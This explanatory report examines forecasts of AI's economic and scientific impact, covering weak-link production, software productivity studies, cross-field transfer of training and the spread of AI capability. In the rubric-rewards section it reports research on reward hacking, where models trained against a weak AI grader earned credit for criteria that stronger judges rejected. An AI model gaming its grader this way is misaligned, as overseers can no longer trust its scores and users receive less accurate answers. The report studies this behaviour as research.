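In a made-up example, a worker splits the day equally between two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it. The result is the product of the two qualities, 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A machine can do the first task at a quality of only 0.4, but it frees the worker to spend the whole day on the second, which raises the result to 0.4 × 1, or 0.4. A manager who compared the machine with the worker task by task would reject it, although it improves the result by 60%. Automating several tasks together can also be worthwhile when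 automating any one of them alone would not be.

In this model, workers' income can rise while AI takes over part of their job, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. The weak-link formula gives the same result. Suppose an industry pays $30 million a year for the tasks that AI will take over and $70 million for the others. After the tenfold gain, output is worth $137 million. If the payment for each task equals what it adds to output, about $6 million goes to the automated tasks and about $131 million to the people doing the rest, who earn 88% more for the same work.

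That is the favourable case, which assumes that the price of the output doesn't fall and that nobody who loses work in the automated tasks competes for the remaining jobs. If customers want only slightly more of the product, the industry may also need fewer people. The gain lasts only while some essential task still needs a person. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes a model in which growth becomes explosive but wages stagnate in the long run.

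Some evidence from earlier automation supports the favourable case. *The Remainder Effect* (Bessen, Denk and Meng, 2022) argues from job advertisements that automation increases employers' demand for detailed skills that strongly affect pay. This evidence doesn't show what happened to workers without those skills.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that "exposure" scores, which add up how much of a job AI could do, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other. If AI can do 60% of a job's tasks, it doesn't follow that 60% of the workers will lose their jobs.

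### What would break the argument

The table shows that the limit disappears once the elasticity reaches 1. The elasticity is low for surgery, since better paperwork can't replace an operation, and higher for business travel, since a video call can replace a trip. Substitution is usually easier over decades than over months, because firms and customers have time to find other ways to get what they want. A low elasticity is therefore a safer assumption for next year than for 2040.

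Firms can also redesign the process. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain. Suppose AI does three of the six steps in a job, and a person needs ten minutes to check its work at each handover. If the AI steps alternate with human ones, checking takes 30 minutes. If they are next to each other, one check at the end may be enough. A small improvement that lets AI do the step between two chains can therefore save far more time than the work on that step alone. The researchers find that AI steps tend to occur together in real work, and that jobs whose AI-suitable steps are scattered use AI less.

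The third possibility is a new product. The formula measures how much more of its existing products an industry can make, so it would have missed AlphaFold's database, which laboratories couldn't have produced by the old methods at any realistic price. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, such as tilling soil with a tractor instead of an ox. They say that a version with new products gave many of the same predictions, but a forecaster looking at one industry should still ask what new products AI would let it sell.

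### Software as a test

Software is the best place to test the argument, because AI is unusually strong at writing code and developers leave detailed records. A *commit* is a saved set of changes, a *pull request* is one or more commits submitted for review, and a *release* is a version packaged for people to use.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because many developers from the same year might have been using AI privately.

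The table shows how much each stage of the work had increased 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, and a supervised agent writes and edits code while the developer watches.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
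| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Agents that work without supervision added another 34% to commits. Adding the three effects gives the study's main figure of about 180% more coding activity, while releases rose by about 30%. The sum combines developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with others who adopted agents in 2025, so it isn't the measured gain of any one group. The figures are also averages of each developer's percentage change, and the least active developers had the largest increases. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter and 62% in the most active, so total commits grew by a smaller percentage than the average.

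Part of the increase may have come from developers adopting tools just before busy periods. To check, the researchers ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect, and the other was followed by 23% more commits, though that tool may itself help developers. Even if the full 23% were bias, most of the effect of supervised agents would remain.

From the autocomplete figures, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human work at the next. By their estimates, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% if AI helped with nothing else. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, which suggests that they also help at later stages. The 0.25 is a rough estimate because it comes from fitting a very simple model to six numbers, but the pattern in the table doesn't depend on it.

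The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase, as measured by ratings on Apple's store and downloads from Google's and Chrome's stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the new apps are poor or people have trouble finding the good ones, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where AI could be more valuable.

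A second study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), examined records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

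That comparison includes everything else that changed at the company. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was that AI raised output to 1.46 times its previous level. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero by the usual standard. The company didn't assign AI tools at random, and it gave developers an unlimited budget for them. He and colleagues consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

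The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so there were twice as many pull requests per reviewer. At least one person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise, but serious faults can take longer to appear.

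The two studies reach different conclusions about why the gains grow over time. He et al. found that output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and then kept rising with use, which suggests learning. Demirer et al. attribute most of the later growth to better models, because the effect among early users of Claude Code jumped when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Neither study can fully separate learning from model improvement, since developers gained experience while the models improved. The distinction matters for a forecast because a company that adopts AI late would get the better models immediately but still have to learn to use them.

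*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) gives a smaller estimate. It found that AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the US but had raised developers' output by only 3.6%. Most of its evidence predates the current agents. Together, the software studies support the weak-link argument for now, but they also show the bottleneck moving as AI starts to do reviews and other later steps.

### Why the wider economy has changed little

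In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Computers raised productivity later, once companies had reorganised work and trained people to use them. AI may be at a similar stage, and Jones and Tonetti's point that the gain comes after the switch also suggests a delay.

Economists who use similar models reach very different totals. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and arrived at 0.7 points. Over ten years, the first estimate would raise productivity by about 1% and the second by about 7%. Both estimates predate the coding agents in the software studies.

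People who expect far more usually doubt that the weak links will last. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth can't accelerate much until AI has removed the vast majority of them. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) objects that this will happen much earlier than Jones assumes. A slow economy today fits both views, because both expect little change while most of the weak links remain. Industries where AI has already taken over the later steps would provide better evidence. If output there still didn't rise, the optimists' case would be weaker.

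### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked at workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development. By mid-2025 their employment had fallen 13% relative to that of young workers in less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

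One explanation is that AI does the simple, well-documented tasks that firms used to give to beginners, while experienced staff know things that nobody has written down. This fits the finding that the fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than assist with it.

Another possible explanation is that the timing is a coincidence. US interest rates began to rise in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. The Stanford economists compared workers within the same firms and also left out technology companies, and the gap remained, so interest rates probably don't fully explain it. However, a firm short of money might still cut junior programmers before junior nurses.

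AI could also reduce hiring without doing any of the work. If applicants can use it to pass a coding test, employers learn less from the test and may prefer people with a track record. Some firms may be hiring less because of what they expect AI to do. In 2025 Shopify's chief executive told staff to show that AI couldn't do a job before asking for more people.

Software studies offer mixed evidence on whether AI helps junior or senior engineers more. He and colleagues found similar gains for both. Demirer and colleagues found the largest percentage gains among the least active developers, who aren't necessarily the youngest. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that beginners used AI most but experienced developers got the benefit. Even a clear answer wouldn't show how hiring would change, because a firm whose juniors become more productive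 might want more of them or fewer.

The gap for young workers also doesn't mean that AI has reduced employment overall. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records and found practically no effect on pay or hours. Their data end in 2024, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones.

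The explanations make different predictions. If high interest rates are the cause, the gap should close as borrowing gets cheaper and hiring recovers. If employers no longer trust their tests, firms that know applicants from internships should keep hiring them. If AI is doing the beginners' work, the gap should grow fastest in the firms that use AI most.

### A procedure for one industry

The earlier cost calculation gives the saving for a single firm. For a whole industry, a forecaster can use the weak-link formula in four steps:

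1. List the tasks that the industry needs, with each one's share of the cost.
2. Mark the tasks that AI does reliably, and estimate the productivity gain after counting the time people spend checking its work.
3. Divide each task's share by its productivity. The task with the largest result is the bottleneck.
4. Find out who is working to remove that bottleneck and what stands in their way.

In a hypothetical software industry, writing code makes up 30% of the work, reviewing and testing it 30%, deciding what to build 20%, and release and support 20%. If AI makes writing code ten times as productive, output rises to 1.37 times its original level. A second tenfold gain in writing code would raise output only to 1.42 times the original level. Doubling the productivity of review and testing instead of making that second gain would raise it to 1.72 times.

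Review and testing is therefore the bottleneck, and companies are already using AI to remove it, as He and colleagues observed. Once review and testing is twice as productive, its result falls from 0.30 to 0.15. Deciding what to build and release and support then have the largest results, at 0.20 each, so the forecaster repeats the fourth step for those two.

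## Testing whether strength in one field carries over to others

In the software example, review and testing became the bottleneck because AI had improved only the writing of code. If training a model to write code also made it better at reviewing code and deciding what to build, those steps would speed up without anyone working on them. A forecast that relies on this kind of transfer needs evidence that training in one field caused the improvement in the other.

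### How to test for transfer

To test for transfer from field A to field B, a researcher can take these steps:

1. Measure a model's score in field B.
2. Train one copy of the model on field A only.
3. Train a second copy, the control, by the same method and for as long, on material from neither field.
4. Search both sets of training material for anything from field B.
5. Measure both copies in field B, and repeat the experiment several times, because training results vary by chance.

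Suppose the first copy's score in field B rises from 40% to 55%, while the control's rises from 40% to 52%. Only 3 points of the first copy's 15-point gain come from field A.

Without a control, researchers can mistake better formatting for better reasoning. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical claims and then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 13% before training, 55% after learning to imitate examples and 65% after reinforcement learning. But its first score was low largely because it didn't format its answers as the scoring program expected, which it learned to do in the imitation stage. The researchers therefore attribute the transfer to the reinforcement stage, which added 10 of the 52 points gained.

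Training can also bring out an ability that the model already had. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) rewarded the answers of a small language model built for mathematics at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so a similar rise after training on chemistry wouldn't show that learning chemistry had improved the model's mathematics.

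Researchers can never fully carry out the fourth step with a language model, because it has read about almost every field before the experiment begins. The test can show that more training in mathematics improves a model's legal work, but it can't show that a model with knowledge of only mathematics could do legal work at all.

Correlated scores, including the common factor in benchmark results, can't replace a direct test of transfer, because a laboratory that improved many fields separately would produce them too. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) counted how many distinct, coherent ideas 30 versions of 19 models could produce. Models with more ideas on general questions usually had more on scientific ones (a correlation of 0.76), but the two rankings differed. Anthropic's models did better on the scientific questions than their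 general scores would suggest, while OpenAI's levelled off. The correlation isn't evidence of transfer, because the researchers didn't train a model on one kind of question and then test it on the other.

### What the training experiments found

Outsiders can't retrain the leading companies' models, so these experiments use much smaller ones with published parameters. *Where and What to Reward?* by Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) comes closest to a sound test. They trained copies of a four-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, using the same training algorithm, and varied only the prompts and the scoring method. For some copies, a program checked the final answer, while for others, a reward model trained on people's preferences scored the whole answer without a correct one for comparison.

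| Training | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics raised the HumanEval code score by 24.4 points, and training on chat raised it by 23.8, a difference of one problem out of 164. This suggests that very little of the gain in code came from mathematics in particular. The chat prompts aren't a perfect control, though, because they cover many subjects and may include some programming.

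At least in mathematics, the gains went beyond formatting. Yin and colleagues classified the errors on MATH-500 and found that the share of answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to about 20%, while correct answers in the wrong format were rare throughout.

Conversation is the better test of whether training on tasks with checkable answers helps with tasks that don't have them. Training on mathematics did help, but the model scored less than half as high as it did with chat training. A model trained on 46 times as many prompts, from many subjects but all with checkable answers, still scored below chat training, at 30.3%.

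In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared six fields, using the same number of training questions for each. Training on questions about tables raised accuracy by 14.6 points in "simulation", where the model has to work out what a program does without running it. Training on mathematics raised it by only 5.0 points. The runs are in effect controls for one another, so at least 9.6 of the 14.6 points depend on which field the model trained on. Mathematics was among the fields that helped the others least.

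To see why, Yang and colleagues looked at the direction in which each field's training pushes the model's parameters. For each field, the gradient *g* lists how fast the model's error in that field changes as each parameter changes. A small training step of size η on field A changes the error in field B by approximately:

change in B's error ≈ −η × (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so a step that helps A also helps B. When they are at right angles, the step has no effect on B, and when they point in opposite directions, it makes B worse. The gradients for mathematics and code aligned weakly, and often negatively, with those for the other fields, and aligned worst with each other. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had already been trained on so much mathematics and code that more training only sharpened an existing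 skill, but they didn't test that explanation. The models had at most four billion parameters, and the approximation holds only for small steps.

The six fields come from an earlier study, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 questions from each field. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved after training on other fields, while performance in logic puzzles, simulation and tables improved little unless the models were trained on those fields directly. The two studies got different results for simulation, possibly because they started from different models, so neither gives a transfer rate that a forecaster could apply elsewhere.

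Cheng and colleagues tested three models that other teams had trained on mathematics or on mainly scientific questions, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. All three scored 1% or less on a set of logic puzzles, while Cheng and colleagues' own model, trained on all six fields, scored 39.4%. Some of the low scores may come from answers in the wrong form, and the training budgets weren't equal. Even so, the scores are lower than we would expect if mathematical reasoning turned into general reasoning.

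Cheng and colleagues also found that training on harder mathematics can transfer less to other fields. Training on difficult problems instead of a mixture raised the model's score on the AIME contest from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered its score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 82.3% to 73.1%. This is one experiment on one model, but it is a reason not to assume that training for record results will help elsewhere.

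Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked whether the method of training matters. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics in two ways. One copy imitated a stronger model's worked solutions, and the other used reinforcement learning on the same problems. Both improved greatly at mathematics, but only the second kept its other abilities:

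| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up claims) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

The pattern also appeared in the paper's survey of more than 20 existing models. It is good evidence that reinforcement learning does less damage than imitation, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from mathematics, because both copies trained on mathematics.

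Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in an index, the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the copy trained by reinforcement learning, the index is about 80% across science, code, planning and medicine. Without one planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, the published scores give an index of about 15%. A small gain in mathematics also inflates the index. A second copy trained by imitation improved only slightly at mathematics and got an index of 741%. The separate scores are therefore a better basis for forecasting.

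*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) offers some second-hand evidence about the largest models. Wiblin recalls that people in the industry had hoped reinforcement learning in mathematics and code would carry over to messier tasks. During 2025 the models got much better at mathematics, logic and coding but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. Anthropic's models later got better at working on their own, which Wiblin attributes to training on those specific tasks. He isn't confident in his account, and the companies keep their training details secret, but the account agrees with the experiments on small models.

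### Rewarding answers by written criteria

If ability doesn't carry over by itself from fields where answers can be checked, developers can try to make answers in other fields checkable. One way is to write criteria for each question and have an AI grader decide which ones an answer meets. This still uses reinforcement learning, but someone has to write the criteria for each new field.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model read a reference answer to each medical or scientific question and write 7 to 20 weighted criteria. In the simplest version, an answer's reward is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If an answer meets two of three essential criteria, each with a weight of 1, and the one optional criterion, with a weight of 0.3, its reward is 2.3/3.3, or 0.70.

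On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the best model trained this way scored 35.9%. Its grader received the whole list of criteria and gave one overall mark. Training with a grader that had neither criteria nor a reference answer gave 23.9%, and adding a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%. A reference answer alone therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to research plans, which are slow and expensive to test by experiment. They extracted research goals and criteria from published papers, and a fixed copy of the original model graded the plans. Experts in machine learning preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of goals. Goel and colleagues report relative improvements of 12 to 22% in further tests, including some in medicine, and say that training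 in one field helped in others. However, AI judges scored those tests using the same kind of criteria, and nobody carried out the plans.

Models learn to satisfy the grader used in training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three stronger models to check the criteria that a grader had newly marked as met during training. With a weak grader, the share of these credited criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. A typical mistake was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

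Even with the stronger grader, judges who didn't see the criteria preferred the original model's answers. The trained model covered more of the listed points but was less accurate and less concise. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used both to train their models and to evaluate them, so some of their gain in medicine may reflect higher scores from that grader rather than better answers. Their smaller gain on GPQA is more reliable because GPQA is a multiple-choice test.

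Developers can also combine both kinds of reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which automatic checks for closed questions and written criteria for open ones worked better together than alone. For a forecaster, the practical sign of progress in a field such as law would be a grader whose verdicts still match experienced lawyers' after a model has trained against it.

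### From Go to mathematical proofs

Google DeepMind's game-playing systems provide the clearest record of how long it takes to move a method between fields. AlphaGo, published in January 2016, searched ahead using one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning. The table traces the method through AlphaGo's successors. The last column gives the time between publications, which overstates the work involved because the teams had other projects.

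| System | What the team kept | What the team rebuilt | Time since the previous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Networks that guide a search | One network instead of two; learning from self-play alone, without human games | 21 months |
| AlphaZero, December 2017 | The learning method and the search | Rules and board descriptions for chess and shogi; treatment of draws | Under 2 months |
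| MuZero, November 2019 | The search and learning from its own play | A learned model of how the game responds, in place of the rules; scoring for video games | Almost 2 years |
| AlphaTensor, October 2022 | AlphaZero's search and learning | Matrix multiplication turned into a one-player game; a new network; artificial practice problems | Almost 3 years |
| AlphaProof, July 2024 | AlphaZero's learning from successful searches | Lean as the judge; a language model to suggest steps; about 80 million formal practice problems | Almost 2 years |

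The move from Go to chess was quick because both are two-player board games with exact rules. Once the team had described the new game, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program at the time, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

The AlphaTensor team turned matrix multiplication into a game. The player starts with a three-dimensional block of numbers that represents the multiplication and tries to reduce it to all zeros in as few moves as possible. Each move subtracts a simple block, which corresponds to one multiplication in the final method. A step can have more than a trillion possible moves, compared with at most 361 in Go, so the old network wouldn't work.

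Every field in the table had an exact score. MuZero learned without being given the rules, but it still needed a game it could play repeatedly and that produced a score. The eight and a half years of reuse therefore include no example of the method working without a reliable score. They also don't show strength in one field carrying over to another, because DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game.

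Other methods have since overtaken the AlphaGo line in both of its mathematical fields, so a forecast based only on that line would have missed them. AlphaTensor multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices in 47 steps, but only in a special arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve, which edits programs with a language model, found the 48-step method for complex numbers. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad on problems that people had translated into Lean. A year later, Gemini Deep Think reached gold working in ordinary language.

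### One insight or many small pieces

The AlphaGo systems also became evidence in an older dispute about how AI would advance. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about this on a blog in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts.

Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could bring progress in many fields at once. He compared people with chimpanzees, whose brains have much the same design as ours. Only people do science, build cities and fly to the Moon, and evolution didn't prepare us for each of those separately. He argued that if a small change in design made people capable in so many fields, a project that found the right insight about intelligence could improve at almost everything and leave its rivals far behind.

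Hanson replied that minds are powerful mainly because of their content, meaning a large stock of particular skills and facts. People surpassed chimpanzees because they could share what they learned and build on it. Most innovations are small, and competitors copy or buy them, so he expected AI to improve piece by piece across many organisations. He admired the Cyc project, whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand, because it took the need for content seriously.

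They returned to the argument in October 2017. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo Zero played better than earlier versions without using centuries of human Go knowledge, and that its design was fairly simple. Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple tools that gave superhuman results, such as programs for sorting lists, and that combining a limited number of them had never produced general intelligence.

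Later events support Yudkowsky on design. Language models learn law, programming and poetry through the same basic training, without a separate architecture for each field. They learn facts from that training too, whereas Cyc's staff had to enter them by hand.

A language model's need for an enormous amount of human writing supports Hanson on content. So do the logic puzzle results in Cheng and colleagues' study, which show how little reinforcement learning in one field may do for another. Wiblin's history of the industry also fits Hanson's view. Companies scaled up next-word prediction, then training on human feedback, then reinforcement learning and longer thinking time. Each brought large gains before the returns diminished.

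Events so far also support Hanson's doubt that one project would leave the rest behind. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs about VP and VNP on the same day, which would be a strange coincidence if one had an insight the other lacked. This evidence is limited, though, because Yudkowsky expected the decisive lead to come from an AI that could improve itself, and projects could be evenly matched until then.

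The two positions are less opposed than they seemed in 2008. A general method can spare researchers from designing a new system for each field, but they must still supply data and a score, which can take years. For next year's forecast, the supply of data and scores in each field is probably more informative than the number of deep insights still to come.

### What followed from the mathematics of 2026

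The mathematical results of autumn 2026 did not test transfer. OpenAI hasn't published its unreleased model's scores in other fields from before and after its mathematical training. Individual models also remained uneven. GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof but succeeded in fewer than a third of its runs in the robot tests, even with every object in view. This doesn't show that mathematical training failed to help, since the robot scores might have been even lower without it.

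The results have been reused mostly within mathematics, where others quickly re-proved and extended the matrix multiplication bound. The method is more likely than the results to matter in other fields. Large groups of agents could work on any problem whose answers a program can check, including parts of theoretical physics, chip design and software security.

In February 2026, *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara and colleagues, 2026) provided an early example in theoretical physics. It concerns a kind of collision between gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, that physicists had assumed couldn't happen. The team worked out the simplest cases by hand, GPT-5.2 Pro found the pattern and proposed a general formula, and another OpenAI model produced a proof. The physicists then checked the formula by established methods. Two of the five researchers were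 affiliated with OpenAI, so the check wasn't fully independent, but any specialist can repeat it on paper. That makes the work close to mathematics, so it provides little evidence about AI's abilities in physics that depends on experiments.

*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution* (Penadés and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes and ranks hypotheses. Researchers at Imperial College London had spent years finding out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Before they published their findings, they put the question to the system, and its top hypothesis matched their answer. Their experiments make it likely that the hypothesis is right. But the system had received an earlier paper by the group that contained part of the answer, so the match is better evidence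 of skill at combining clues than of independent discovery.

In chemistry, Microsoft's MatterGen designs crystals with requested properties. One of its crystals had roughly the requested stiffness, but again the compound probably wasn't new. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni and colleagues, 2025) reports that a laboratory made the crystal and measured a stiffness within 20% of the target. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, then argued that the compound had been known since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data.

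All three cases predate the autumn proofs, so the proofs can't have led to them. The newer claims in physics and biology that came with the proofs, such as the quantum-gravity paper and the enzyme system, remain disputed. A few months is too short for most experiments, so the lack of confirmed results so far is only weak evidence that none will follow.

### The argument from measurement

Many scientists think the delay will be long because their fields depend on what people can measure. The physicist Adam Frank argues that mathematics follows formal rules, as chess does, whereas scientists in other fields have to find out by experiment what the world contains. He adds in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026) that AI can't anticipate what new experiments will show. People can't either, so his point shows that AI will need experiments, not that it will be poor at choosing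 or interpreting them.

At the Pujiang Innovation Forum in September 2026, Stanford postdoctoral researcher Kejun Ying explained why AlphaFold was an exception, according to ScienceNet's *当数学堡垒被攻克，其他学科能否迎来AI突破时刻？* (2026). The positions of a protein's atoms describe its structure almost completely, and scientists had collected such data for decades. By contrast, a common way of studying single cells records only how active each gene is at one moment. Ying compared this to giving a language model the frequency of each letter in a book instead of the text. Even a larger model can't recover the story from letter counts, because many books can have the same counts.

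AlphaFold's test supports him. In 2020 the organisers of CASP, a regular contest in structure prediction, gave teams protein sequences whose structures weren't yet public. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100. Measured protein structures made both the training and a fair independent check possible, so a field without such measurements can't train or test a model in the same way.

In materials science, making a material can take longer than measuring it. Cheng Qian of the Suzhou Laboratory said that a material can take decades to go from theoretical design to industrial production, and that graphene still faces major barriers to widespread use after more than 20 years. He would see cutting that time to three to five years as the breakthrough, rather than predicting another superconductor. Linfeng Zhang, the founder of the AI company DP Technology, called for automated laboratories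 and a formal language for scientific reasoning, similar to Lean but able to handle probabilities. His company stands to gain from both, but he could still be right that they are needed.

The argument is strong when the main obstacle is missing data, and weaker when existing data could already answer the question. The bacterial case was partly the second kind, because some of the clues had already been published. A forecaster can apply the argument by asking whether two different explanations would produce the same measurements with today's instruments. If they would, a more capable model won't settle the question until someone takes a better measurement, though AI may also improve the instruments.

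### Novices in a biology laboratory

Even when a model can answer questions correctly, a person may not be able to use the answers in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of standard biology tasks between June and August 2025. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet.

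Among participants with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, the main outcome, compared with 6.6% of those without. The difference was not statistically significant. The models had scored well on written biology tests, but they gave participants no clear advantage in the laboratory.

The trial can't rule out a sizeable effect, because only about four people in one group and five in the other finished. By a rough calculation, the 95% range for the language-model group's success rate runs from about a fifth of the internet group's rate to nearly three times it. The language-model group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times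 as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The result is even weaker evidence about newer models. If the novices failed mainly because the models gave them poor advice, better models should help them more. If they failed because they lacked manual practice or their samples got contaminated, better written advice might change little, although a model that watched through a camera and corrected mistakes could help. To separate these explanations, researchers could repeat the trial with current models and add a third group that gets advice by text from an experienced biologist. If that group also did no better than the internet group, the obstacle would be practical skill rather than the quality of the advice.

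## Comparing possible courses of spread and what each would imply

If training in one field does little for most others, weak fields will need some other way to catch up, or they may stay behind. A *course of spread* is one of the possible ways in which strength in some fields could, or could fail to, reach the others over time. Four are worth comparing:

1. Strength stays confined to checkable fields such as mathematics and programming.
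2. Fields follow one by one, as people collect data and build checkers for them.
3. Ability transfers broadly, so training in a few fields improves models in nearly all of them.
4. AI that is strong at AI research removes the remaining weaknesses.

The first three courses are rival descriptions of how weak fields develop. The fourth concerns who does the research and how fast, so it can combine with the second or third. AI systems doing the research could build one checker after another or find a training method that transfers broadly. A forecaster should therefore give the first three probabilities that add up to 100% and estimate the fourth separately.

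### Strength stays in checkable fields

The first course follows if reinforcement learning supplies most new ability, works well only with a reliable score, and produces skills that don't transfer to other fields. The disappointments of 2025 support the last premise. Wiblin reports that a senior employee of an AI company used to see transfer from checkable fields to messier ones as a plausible route to very fast progress, but now considers it basically ruled out and expects AGI later as a result.

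The computing required is another obstacle. A model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning in one attempt at a problem, but the checker returns only "right" or "wrong", without showing which step mattered. Wiblin cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that this training may use computing only a millionth as efficiently as learning to predict the next word. Wiblin adds that the world doesn't have enough chips to scale it up another thousandfold.

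The steady gains that Mertens and colleagues found across thousands of ordinary written tasks count against this course, because few of those tasks have an automatic checker. The economic evidence is less clear than it looks. Stanford HAI finds the largest productivity gains in structured work with easily monitored output, but such work can't always be checked automatically. In the studies it cites, output rose by 26% in software development and about 15% in customer support. The largest gain, 50%, was in marketing, where a manager can count advertisements but no program can tell whether they are good.

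### Fields follow one by one

The second course assumes that developers can build a usable dataset and grader for a field once doing so is worth the money, but that each field takes separate work. Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles fit this pattern, since they stayed near zero until developers had the test and then rose quickly. The pattern also fits Wiblin's view that Anthropic's models got better at working alone because Anthropic trained them on tasks that require it.

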